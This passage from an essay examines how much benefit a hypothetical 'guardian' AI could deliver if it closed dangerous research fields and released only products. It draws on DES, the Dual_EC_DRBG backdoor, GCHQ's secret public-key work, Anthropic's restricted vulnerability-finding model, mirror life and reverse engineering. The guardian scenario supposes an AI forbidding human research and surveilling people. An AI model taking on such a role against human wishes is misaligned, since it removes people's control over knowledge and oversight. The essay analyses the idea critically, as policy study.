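IBM knew about the attack by 1974 but said nothing after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. Explaining the tables would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. The method stayed out of the open literature until about 1990, when several researchers published versions of it. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir used it to break a version of DES shortened to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. They estimated that an attack on the full cipher would need about 160 trillion chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered too many to be practical.

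During those sixteen years, users could test DES as much as they liked, but they could not tell what the tables were for. Outsiders therefore missed the strength that IBM had built into them, though they correctly identified the weakness that the NSA had favored, a short key. The NSA had wanted 48 bits and IBM 64, and they settled on 56. Critics objected to the key length from the start, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found a DES key in under three days by trying one key after another.

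Once the attack was public, anyone could confirm that the tables resisted it far better than random ones would. This largely cleared the designers of suspicion, but it was possible only because outsiders had rediscovered the attack the designers were hiding. If a guardian AI prevented rediscovery, nobody could clear it of suspicion in this way.

The 1994 explanation did not settle everything. According to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, a textbook by the security expert Bruce Schneier, Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since then, and Coppersmith did not answer. His silence is hard to interpret, because an honest person with secrets to keep may have to refuse all such questions. If he answered only when the truth was reassuring, his first refusal would reveal the secret.

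The designers also did not anticipate every attack. In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, which needs fewer messages than the attack the tables were meant to stop. A superintelligence might leave less for outsiders to find, but DES was better understood after outsiders were allowed to study it.

### A generator with unexplained constants

The NSA also helped develop a later standard with unexplained numbers, and this time the suspicions were probably correct. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the body that had adopted DES, approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Computers need random numbers to make keys, and someone who can predict the numbers can usually work out the keys.

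The generator uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points that one can add together and multiply by whole numbers. It also keeps a secret number *s*. At each step it calculates *sQ* and outputs most of one coordinate of the result. Then it calculates *sP* to get the next secret number. Calculating *sQ* from *s* is easy, but no practical way to recover *s* from *sQ* was publicly known.

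There is always some number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Anyone who knows *d* can use the fact that

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

They can turn an output into the next secret number and then predict everything that follows. The generator leaves out 16 bits of the coordinate, but they can try all 65,536 possibilities.

Whoever chose the points would have a back door only if they had picked *d* first and calculated the points from it, rather than picking the points at random. The points look the same in both cases, and finding *d* from them was as hard as breaking the curve. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, showed that such a back door was possible. They said they were not accusing anyone of having put it there, and they could not have known whether anyone had.

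Stronger evidence came in September 2013, when newspapers reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The documents indicated that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards, and this one in particular. NIST promptly advised people to stop using the generator and dropped it the following year. The NSA has not admitted to a back door, though most cryptographers believe there was one.

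A user who compared DES with Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006 would have seen two complete public algorithms, each with the NSA behind it and each containing numbers that nobody had explained. The user would have had no good way to tell that these numbers made DES stronger but probably made Dual_EC_DRBG useless against the NSA. Users can't tell from a product whether its maker had good intentions. Even years of good products would not settle the question, because by 2006 the NSA could already point to DES as proof that its secret advice had been good.

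Third parties can exploit a back door too. In December 2015 the network equipment company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in its firewalls. The firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG with Juniper's own choice of *Q*, and researchers worked out that someone had replaced that *Q* in 2012. Whoever did so could presumably read the encrypted traffic without knowing the NSA's secret number, because they could pick a *Q* for which they knew their own. Juniper's customers did not notice for three years because both constants were unexplained and looked equally arbitrary.

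### An invention that GCHQ kept to itself

Secrecy can also deprive people of the product. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to agree on a key beforehand, which was expensive for armies and impossible for strangers. Public-key cryptography removes this need. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps private a second key that decrypts it.

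James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, concluded in 1970 that people could in principle send secret messages without first sharing a secret key. In 1973 his new colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, *n*. The sender raises the message, written as a number, to the power *n*, divides by *n* and sends the remainder. Recovering the message is easy for someone who knows the two primes but seemed practically impossible for anyone else. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

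GCHQ published none of this work and made little use of it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, in California, published the general idea and a method much like Williamson's. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced the system now called RSA, which includes Cocks's scheme as a special case. They knew nothing of the British work. GCHQ acknowledged the work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

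The knowledge therefore stayed secret for two to six years, depending on which part one counts, and GCHQ's own role stayed secret for more than twenty. In the meantime, outsiders could not check the work because none of it was public. How often people independently make the same discovery matters a lot for a guardian, and the GCHQ case is only one example.

If Diffie and the others had been forbidden to work on the problem, the delay would have lasted as long as GCHQ wished. By 1997 public-key cryptography protected shopping and banking on the web, which no one at GCHQ was planning for in 1973. The agency judged the idea by its own needs and saw no great use for it. A superintelligence that cared about people would presumably do better, but it would still have to think of every use by itself, because people can't ask for a product they don't know is possible.

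Releasing only the product would also have been difficult here. People have to run an encryption method on their own computers, and anyone who has the software can study the mathematics in it.

### Software repairs before explanations

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and organizations access so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic also used the model to search for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read.

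The public gets a repaired program before it gets the details of a software flaw. The industry usually keeps those details secret for 90 days after discovery, or for about 45 days after a repair becomes available, so that users have time to update. The exception is the software's maintainers, who receive a detailed report because they have to write the repair. A guardian could not make that exception in a restricted field.

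Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of May 22, gave figures for the open-source search:

- The model found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity.
- Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real, and that 1,094 (62.4 per cent) really were high or critical.
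- Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws.
- Maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530.

From these results, Anthropic projected that the search had already found nearly 3,900 flaws of high or critical severity. This assumes that the unassessed flaws were similar to the ones the firms had assessed, and Anthropic did not say in the update how the assessed flaws were chosen.

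In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that almost nothing had been patched and that there was "something fishy" about the data. He objected that Anthropic would not release the details and was in effect asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

The low number of repairs is probably the weaker part of Schneier's complaint. Anthropic explained that most of the 90-day periods had not yet ended, that some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and that many were overwhelmed. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. These explanations are plausible for projects that depend on volunteers. But Schneier's point about trust is still valid, because Anthropic chose what to count and what to publish. Chris Drake, a reader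 of his blog, replied that Schneier could not know that the model was no better than others without the data, which had been kept secret.

Outsiders could check individual repairs, though. An Anthropic researcher had mentioned a flaw that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) searched OpenBSD's public records and found a repair from March 25 that matched the description, surrounded by code about 27 years old. He concluded that the danger was credible and that restricting the model was reasonable. His search also shows a drawback of openness, since attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw in copies of the software that nobody has updated.

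Willison could check one example because he reads code and OpenBSD publishes its own. That check supported the general claim, though he could not verify the thousands of other examples. The outside security firms also helped, because they could assess flaws that the public could not yet see. A guardian AI could allow spot checks of its products, but outside assessors would be harder to find. The security firms had learned their trade while research in their field was open, and after some decades of restriction there might be nobody left with the training.

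The model was also out of reach only briefly. In May, Anthropic expected many companies to have equally capable models soon and said it would release its own once it had better safeguards. By November, it was offering the public a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards against cybersecurity misuse. Security organizations could apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of the same underlying model.

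### A warning without the findings

The weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, 2026 are harder to fix than the software flaws found in Project Glasswing. A maintainer can repair a program in two weeks, but replacing a cryptographic method means changing software and equipment worldwide. The companies expect fixing their own systems alone to take until the first half of 2027. If they published the details now, attackers would have them long before most people could protect themselves.

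Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On December 2, three days before the companies spoke publicly, the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move immediately to the newer, quantum-resistant standards. The next day, the Financial Times connected the warning to the two companies. The methods have stayed secret so far, but the public learned that there was something to find almost as soon as the government acted.

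Further hints soon followed, including a Financial Times report that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of RSA. This was meant to reassure people, and probably did, but as reassurances about a secret often do, it also narrowed down what the secret was and gave other researchers one less place to look.

The public cannot check the findings. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid. This was the best outside confirmation, but his agency is part of GCHQ and had learned about the discovery from the NSA. People who remember Dual_EC_DRBG might not be reassured that two intelligence agencies agreed everyone should change their encryption quickly for reasons they could not reveal. A better reason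 to trust the recommended standards is that outsiders have spent years trying to break them.

The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. This would have come close to making cryptography a restricted field, at least for the two companies. In their joint statement, the companies did not mention a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models, and were adding safeguards to stop the models from helping people develop new attacks.

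The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in Fortune that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. In her view, nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If research slows in the United States, the country's adversaries may find the same weaknesses while Americans are still using the old methods. Her argument is convincing as things stand, but it would be much less so under a guardian that could also stop the adversaries.

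Even then, there would be another argument for continuing. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Many capable researchers make those attempts and publish their failures. If only the guardian were allowed to try, people would have no failures to look at and would have to rely on its claim that a cipher was strong.

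## Which benefits of a restricted field can be delivered as products?

How much a guardian AI could preserve of a restricted field's benefits depends on what people need the knowledge for. Hospitals that bought radioisotopes from Oak Ridge lost little by not knowing how to build a reactor, but cryptographers would lose nearly everything if someone gave them ciphers and forbade them to study the mathematics. Most fields offer some benefits that can be delivered as products and some that require the knowledge itself.

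### From vaccines to theories

Finished goods lose the least value when the research behind them stays secret. A vaccine protects people who don't know how it works, and an alloy can hold up a bridge even if the engineer doesn't know how its atoms are arranged. But the guardian would still have to publish what users need to know, such as how much load the alloy can bear, how it ages and how to weld it. Some goods also go out of date. Manufacturers regularly change the flu vaccine because the virus changes, so a single delivery would soon lose much of its value.

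A service, unlike a finished bridge, lasts only as long as its provider keeps running it. A doctor might send the guardian a sample of a patient's tumor and get back a drug for that tumor alone. The patient would get the full benefit without anyone learning how to design the drug, but if the guardian stopped, the next patient would get nothing.

Research instruments and methods are harder to release. Suppose the guardian has closed virus engineering and invents a machine that builds any virus from a typed sequence. Researchers would value the machine because it lets them do the work the guardian forbids. The guardian could release a limited version, but each limit would rule out some useful experiments. It can still release instruments for use in fields that remain open, as when biologists used radioisotopes. A microscope that relied on secret physics could still be fully useful to a botanist.

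Theory that feeds other fields does not survive at all. Quantum theory began in 1900 as an attempt to explain the light that hot objects give off. Chemists later used it to explain why atoms bond, and engineers used it to design electronics. A guardian that had closed atomic physics in 1900 to prevent the atomic bomb could have supplied electricity, isotopes and even transistors. It could not have given chemists quantum theory without reopening much of the field. (People may also value understanding for its own sake, which is a separate loss.)

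### Improvements that users make

Users often change a product after it leaves its maker, though so far I have treated it as complete at that point. In *Democratizing Innovation*, Eric von Hippel (2005) describes how users make these changes by trial and error. Someone bored with roller skating takes the wheels off the skates, fixes them under a board and rides it down a hill. The ride goes wrong in ways they did not predict, and they use what they learned to build a better board.

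Users have innovated in heavy industry too. According to BBVA OpenMind, user firms developed nearly all the most important innovations in oil refining, and firms that needed lathes and milling machines were the first to build them. Users also developed about 80 per cent of the most important innovations in scientific instruments.

Users could still make some of these improvements if the guardian released only products. The inventor of the skateboard needed wheels but did not need to know how to make ball bearings. Doctors can discover by observation that a drug for one disease helps with another. But if the drug made patients sick, doctors could report this to the guardian but could not try a slightly different molecule. Users would lose the most in scientific instruments, where they have contributed a great deal and a guardian would have the most reason to withhold the product.

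A guardian could recover some of this loss with what von Hippel calls toolkits. Users often find it hard to convey what they know about their own needs, so a manufacturer gives them tools to design a product themselves, within the limits of what it can make. A doctor might choose how long a drug should last and whether patients should swallow or inhale it, and the guardian would then make that version. This would preserve only the improvements that the toolkit's designer had allowed for, and I doubt that any roller skate maker's toolkit would have let users design a skateboard.

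### Inventions that combine ideas

Closing a field also reduces what people can invent in other fields. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get better ones. Every new idea can then be combined with all the others.

If a guardian closed a field containing a tenth of all ideas, most of the lost combinations would be between that field and other subjects. Of all possible pairs of ideas, about 81 per cent (0.9²) would lie outside the field and remain available. About 1 per cent would lie entirely inside it, and the other 18 per cent would join one of its ideas to an idea from an open field.

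This may matter less than it seems. *Recombinant Growth* mainly argues that growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to think of new ideas than by their ability to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones. If people already have more combinations of ideas than they can develop, they could work on those outside the restricted field.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) develops Weitzman's approach by looking for the best "recipe" among combinations of any number of ingredients. With 100 ingredients there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible recipes, and removing ten ingredients eliminates more than 99.9 per cent of them. But if the quality of recipes follows an exponential distribution, in which excellent ones are very rare, the best one improves roughly with the logarithm of the number of recipes. Removing a tenth of the ingredients would then make the best recipe only about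 a tenth worse. This estimate assumes that the removed ingredients, here the closed ideas, are no better than average, which may well be wrong for biology.

People can also combine products without understanding how they work. They could put the guardian's alloy in a new engine, though they could not apply the principle behind it to ceramics. Farmers bred better crops long before anyone knew about genes, but they could grow each new generation from seed. Drugs do not reproduce, so people could not improve them this way.

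### Could the guardian do the inventing itself?

One reply is that people would not need to improve or combine anything, because the guardian could do both. This is convincing for combinations, since the guardian would know the closed field and all the open ones, and could search for useful connections far faster than human researchers. Improvements are harder because the guardian would also need to know what people want.

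The economist Friedrich Hayek raised this problem for central planners in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He argued that nobody has all the knowledge an economy depends on, because much of it concerns particular circumstances that only the people on the spot know about. A shipper, for example, knows which vessels are about to sail half empty. Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

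A guardian could learn from prices too, by selling its products and seeing what people paid for them. Prices give more weight to the wants of the rich, so the guardian would also have to find out what a clinic with no money and no refrigerator needed. A guardian with the worldwide surveillance that Goertzel imagined for his AI Nanny would know much more about people's circumstances than any planner Hayek had in mind.

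But neither prices nor surveillance would reveal wants that people do not have yet. People often discover what they want by using things, and nobody preferred one skateboard to another before skateboards existed. A guardian would have to predict such wants, or release many different products and watch what people did with them. I think this is a small problem for a fatal disease, since patients plainly want a cure, but a large one for a general-purpose technology such as public-key cryptography, whose uses GCHQ did not foresee.

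### Mirror-image molecules and mirror bacteria

Mirror-image biology is a real field in which scientists are trying to keep the benefits and avoid a catastrophe. Many molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, while DNA is right-handed. Chemists can make mirror images of these molecules. The body breaks the mirror versions down more slowly, and they usually provoke a weaker immune response, both of which are useful in a drug.

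The properties of mirror-image molecules would be alarming in a living thing. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that bacteria made entirely of such molecules could escape many immune defenses and natural predators. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create such bacteria one day, recommended that nobody do so, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary.

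They recommended no new restrictions on chemically synthesizing mirror-image proteins and nucleic acids for medicine and research, as long as the aim was not to create an organism. They thought mirror bacteria would have limited benefits. The bacteria might produce mirror-image drugs, but there are other ways to make the same molecules.

Discussions since then have mostly kept to this distinction. Two of the scientists explained in Think Global Health that the molecules cannot replicate in the environment or evolve to become more dangerous. In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), WHO describes the molecules as "not a focus of concern", though perhaps not free of risk, and expects that chemical synthesis could produce enough of them for medicine. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rates the molecules as low risk and self-replicating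 mirror life as extraordinarily high risk. Mirror life is still hypothetical, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create it in ten to thirty years.

Not everyone accepts the warning. In BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, the biochemist David Perrin says the evidence that mirror bacteria could evade the immune system is not strong. Even those who do accept the warning disagree about research that falls between single molecules and an organism. Much of this disagreement is about making a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the structure that makes a cell's proteins. Zhu (2025), whose laboratory in China has been trying to make a simplified one since 2016, expects it to speed up drug discovery drastically. He thinks restrictions on basic research would be premature, and proposes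 a later checkpoint for reviewing the rules. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that one speaker at a September 2025 workshop thought the ribosome might be a red line. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but says in *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) that he could accept it if no one ever put it into a cell.

The width of the safety margin affects how many benefits people lose. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that the adviser Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines. In Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a scientist at the research organization RAND wants a margin too wide for malicious groups to cross alone, and accepts that it may rule out some beneficial uses. Secrecy is not a feasible alternative for now because the materials and skills are available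 around the world, according to Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*.

A guardian could resolve the dispute over the ribosome by keeping the only one, using it to make molecules, and sending those to laboratories and hospitals. Fady's condition would then depend on the guardian alone. Researchers could not work with the ribosome themselves, but they could still request molecules to test.

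If the guardian chose a very wide margin and closed all of mirror-image biology, people would keep some benefits and lose others. Most of the examples below come from Zhu, and the example of using mirror-image proteins to work out protein structures comes from Ireland. The estimates in the last column are mine.

| Benefit | Form | How much would survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-lasting drugs | Finished good | Nearly all |
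| Sugar that tastes sweet but has no calories | Finished good | Nearly all |
| Durable enzymes that break down plastic | Finished good | Nearly all |
| Data storage in mirror-image DNA | Service, if the guardian reads the data | All, while the service runs |
| Proteins that help reveal the structure of other proteins | Research tool for an open field | Most |
| A ribosome for discovering drugs | Research tool for the closed field | Little, except as a service |
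| Insight into why life has one handedness | Theory | None |

### The share that products can deliver

Let *B* be everything people would gain from a field if they had both its products and its knowledge, leaving catastrophes aside. Let *D* be what they would gain from the products and services alone. The share of the benefit that a guardian can deliver as products is then

*s* = *D* / *B*

Both quantities should cover the same discoveries, so that *s* lies between 0 and 1. A superintelligence might also discover far more than human researchers would have. This separate advantage could make product-only release attractive even where *s* is low.

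Nobody can measure *s* exactly, but one can estimate it by asking how much of a field's benefit takes each form and how much of that form survives. Suppose 95 per cent of the value of finished goods survives, 80 per cent of services, 20 per cent of instruments and methods, and none of theory. These percentages are only for illustration. If finished goods make up 70 per cent of a field's benefit, services 10, instruments 15 and theory 5, then

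*s* = (0.70 × 0.95) + (0.10 × 0.80) + (0.15 × 0.20) + (0.05 × 0) ≈ 0.78

The same method gives 0.35 for a more basic field, with 20 per cent in finished goods, 10 in services, 40 in instruments and 30 in theory.

Medicine should have a high *s* where a disease is common and patients all need much the same product. The value is lower where users have to adapt a product to their own circumstances, or where the guardian seals it so tightly that they can't. It also depends on how much the guardian restricts. If the guardian forbade only mirror bacteria, *s* would be close to 1 on Adamala and colleagues' account, since chemists could supply nearly everything useful that the bacteria would have made. If it restricted all of mirror-image biology, *s* would be lower, because people would also lose the research tools and the theory.

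The estimate of *s* also depends on the period it covers, because theory often takes decades to produce benefits. Engineers built the first transistor in 1947, almost half a century after quantum theory began. An estimate for atomic physics that covered only the ten years after 1900 would have given theory almost no weight, and *s* would have been much too high.

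## What can be learned by taking a product apart?

People can examine any product that a guardian AI releases. A curious chemist or a hostile government could run it until it broke, cut it open and analyze the pieces. How much they would learn depends on the product, but they would learn something even without opening it.

Releasing a cure reveals that it is possible and what it does, and using it can also reveal how it works. In 1991, when nobody understood how the immune-suppressing drug rapamycin worked, biologists in Basel exposed yeast to it and looked for what had changed in the rare cells that survived. They found changes in two genes, which they named TOR, for "target of rapamycin". Later research showed that related genes help to control growth in animals and plants. A drug from a restricted field could be just as useful to people who wanted to know what the guardian was hiding.

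Taking a product apart mostly reveals what it is made of. The higher rungs on the ladder of disclosure take more work:

| What people want to know | How they could find out | How much they would usually learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That it is possible | Hearing that the product exists | Everything |
| What it does | Using it | Most of it, except rare or delayed effects |
| What it is made of | Analyzing it | Nearly everything for a simple drug, less for a complex one |
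| How it works | Studying its structure and what it acts on | Often a good deal, sometimes only after decades |
| How to make it | Working backward from its composition | Enough for a simple drug, often too little for a complex one |
| The general theory | Comparing many products | Little from one product, more from each new one |

### What a copy costs

Most evidence about reverse engineering comes from companies that wanted to copy a rival's product. *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* (Samuelson and Scotchmer, 2002) divides the job into four stages: noticing that a product is worth copying, taking it apart, working out how to manufacture it, and bringing the copy to market. Manufacturing can be the hard part, because much of the know-how behind an ordinary product never leaves the factory.

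The economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner measured the cost of imitation in 1981. As Mansfield recounts in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they collected data on 48 new products from firms that made chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, a legal imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as the original and took about 70 per cent as long. For about half of the products, though, the imitation cost either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent as much as the original. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovator had specialized experience that its rivals lacked.

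These figures could overstate or understate how hard it would be to learn from a guardian's products. They include building a factory and launching the product, which someone who only wanted the knowledge could skip. But the imitators were established firms that already knew the general science, and in a restricted field nobody but the guardian would know it. The products that cost as much to copy as to invent are probably the closest comparison, since a superintelligence would be much further ahead of everyone else than any of the innovating firms was. The figures for 14 of the 48 products are the innovators' own estimates, because nobody had copied those products yet.

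Information about a product can spread faster than copies of it. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally learned the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year. They learned some of this from employees who changed jobs and suppliers who talked, sources that a guardian AI would not have.

Computer chips were once far cheaper to copy than the average product. Samuelson and Scotchmer report that by 1983 a new chip cost $40 million to $50 million to develop, while a rival could clone one in three to six months for $50,000 to $100,000, between 1/1,000 and 1/400 as much. Some commentators thought the industry had exaggerated the problem when it asked Congress for protection, but a chip does carry its circuit design on it, and a rival with its own factory needed little else to make a copy.

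Samuelson and Scotchmer conclude that the law is usually right to allow reverse engineering of manufactured goods, because copying is expensive and slow enough for most inventors to recover their investment. This reasoning doesn't apply to a guardian, which has no investment to recover and needs to keep its hazardous methods secret. A method for making plagues would be just as dangerous if someone worked it out from a product more than five years after its release.

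### Simple drugs and biological drugs

A well-equipped laboratory can quickly work out the structure of a simple drug like aspirin, whose molecule has 21 atoms, and chemists can then look for a way to make it from ordinary chemicals. Mansfield notes that without patents it would often have been quick and fairly cheap to find out what a new drug contained and start producing it. Before India joined the international agreement on patents, medicines there were very cheap because local companies could easily copy the drugs' chemical structures.

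Biological drugs are much harder to copy. An antibody has more than 20,000 atoms, and manufacturers produce it in living cells. Analysis can reveal the order of its amino acids, but the cells also fold the protein and attach sugars to it. The result depends on which cells the manufacturer uses and how it feeds and handles them. The original maker does not share its cells or its process, so a competitor has to develop its own cells and adjust its process until the product is close enough. This is why regulators call the copy a biosimilar and not a generic.

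In 2009 the US Federal Trade Commission estimated that an ordinary generic drug took three to five years and $1 million to $5 million to develop. It expected a biosimilar to take eight to ten years and cost $100 million to $200 million, at least twenty times as much.

Some of that difference would not protect a guardian's secrets, because it pays for clinical trials to convince regulators that the copy works as well as the original. A person who wanted the knowledge for a bad purpose could skip those trials. Analysis is also getting better. In October 2025 the Food and Drug Administration proposed dropping one type of clinical trial for many biosimilars, partly because laboratory tests had become better than the trial at detecting differences between two products.

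A guardian could still release drugs that depend heavily on how they are made, but this would not work for every biological product. Suppose the one-injection cure for a brain disease is an engineered virus that carries a working gene into the patient's cells. A sequencing machine could read the virus's whole genome from a vial, and the horsepox experiment in Canada showed that scientists can rebuild a virus from its sequence. If the restricted field is virus engineering, the cure would contain a worked example of what the guardian wanted to withhold.

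### The Soviet copy of the B-29

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy them. Tupolev's engineers took one apart, used another for flight tests and training, and kept the third for reference. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947.

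The copy first flew about two years after it was ordered, and Boeing's prototypes had taken roughly as long. Tupolev's engineers did not have to design the bomber, but they had to work out how to make it with Soviet materials. American aluminum sheet was sized in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet in millimeters, so the engineers had to choose a new thickness for many parts and check that each part would be strong enough without being too heavy. They also used Soviet engines, because Soviet industry already had a suitable one in development.

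Three samples were enough because the Soviet Union already had aircraft factories and people who understood flight. Its engineers learned from the bombers which of many possible designs worked. If a guardian had closed aeronautics fifty years earlier, the same engineers could have measured every part and still not have known why the wing had its shape. They might still have built a copy, since that does not require knowing the reason for the shape, but they would have had much more trouble building something different, such as a faster bomber. This helps a guardian that mainly fears new weapons, but it does not help if the product is dangerous as it stands.

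### Repairs that point to the flaw

When a software company fixes a security flaw, it changes the code that contained it. Anyone with both the old and new versions can look for the difference, and attackers have done so for decades.

A skilled person used to need days or weeks to turn a patch into a working attack. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. AI was not yet much help with this work, so other causes must explain most of that drop. By 2026 the best AI models could do much of the analysis cheaply, in hours or less. Withholding the details of a flaw for some weeks after the patch, as Project Glasswing did, therefore protects users less than it used to.

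A guardian's protective products would have the same weakness. If it released a vaccine against a virus that nobody had seen, the vaccine would contain a piece of that virus or instructions for making that piece. A detector for a new explosive would have to respond to something in the explosive. People who examined these products would learn which dangers the guardian took seriously, and a little about how to create them. The guardian could disguise a product by making it protect against many things, most of them harmless or already known. That would cost more and might work less well, but an attacker would have a long list of possible dangers to sort through.

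### What mathematics allows

Software is the easiest product to examine, since users can copy it perfectly and test each copy as often as they like. Suppose the guardian wanted to release a program that could design a drug for any patient, without revealing the biology behind it. How well could it hide the method?

One limit applies even if nobody ever sees the code. Take a program that multiplies each of *n* inputs by a secret weight and adds a constant:

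*f*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) = *a*₁*x*₁ + … + *aₙxₙ* + *b*

If a product multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a secret weight and adds the results to a secret constant *b*, a user can find all the secrets with *n* + 1 questions. Setting every input to 0 gives *b*, and setting one input at a time to 1 gives *b* plus each weight in turn. No casing or encryption can prevent this, because the user needs only the answers. If the product is instead a table of random answers, knowing a million of them doesn't help anyone guess the next. Useful science is usually somewhere in between, with patterns that people and machine learning systems are good at finding. AI developers already train new models on the answers of older ones, which can copy much of an ability without access to the older model's insides. A guardian could limit how many questions people asked, but that would also limit how many patients got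 a drug.

Some programs are hard to learn from their answers, and for those it would help to have an obfuscator. This is a tool that rewrites a program so that it still works but is unreadable. Ideally, someone who had the rewritten code would learn nothing that they couldn't have learned by running it. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. A simplified version of their proof uses two functions that share two long random secrets, *α* and *β*:

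- *C*(*x*) gives *β* if *x* = *α*, and 0 otherwise.
- *D*(*P*) takes a program *P* as its input. It gives 1 if *P* answers *β* when asked about *α*, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only choose inputs for *C* and see its outputs will almost certainly never try *α*, so *C* will seem to return 0 for every input. *D* will seem to do the same, because nobody can write a program that passes its test without knowing the secrets. But someone who has the code of *C*, however scrambled, can give it to *D* as an input, and *D* will return 1. They then know that *C* does not always return 0, which they could not have learned from inputs and outputs alone. Barak and his colleagues combined the two functions into a single program whose code always reveals something that its outputs do not.

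Nobody would write such a program for a practical purpose, so the proof doesn't settle whether a guardian could hide a particular useful one. It does show that no general method can work on whatever program the guardian wants to release.

Cryptographers have a weaker guarantee called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same answer to every input, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. The obfuscated program therefore reveals no more than any other program of about the same size that does the same job. But if every reasonably short program for designing the drugs makes the biology obvious, the obfuscated one may too.

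How to build such an obfuscator was unknown for years. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proved that one exists if four assumptions hold:

- A certain problem on elliptic curves is hard, even though the curves allow an extra operation called a pairing.
- It is hard to solve a system of linear equations if every answer is slightly wrong. Cryptographers call this learning with errors.
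- It is hard to solve one if a small fraction of the answers are completely wrong. This is learning parity with noise.
- There is a very simple way to stretch a short random string into a longer one that still looks random.

Each has to hold in a strong, "subexponential" form. Roughly, the time needed to break it must grow at least as fast as 2 raised to the power *n*^*ε*, where *n* is the problem size and *ε* is a fixed positive number, which may be small.

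In October 2026 AI overturned a well-known assumption that sounds similar, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It holds that any method for solving 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with *n* variables can be true, must take at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) also refuted it, using an algorithm that an internal Claude model had discovered.

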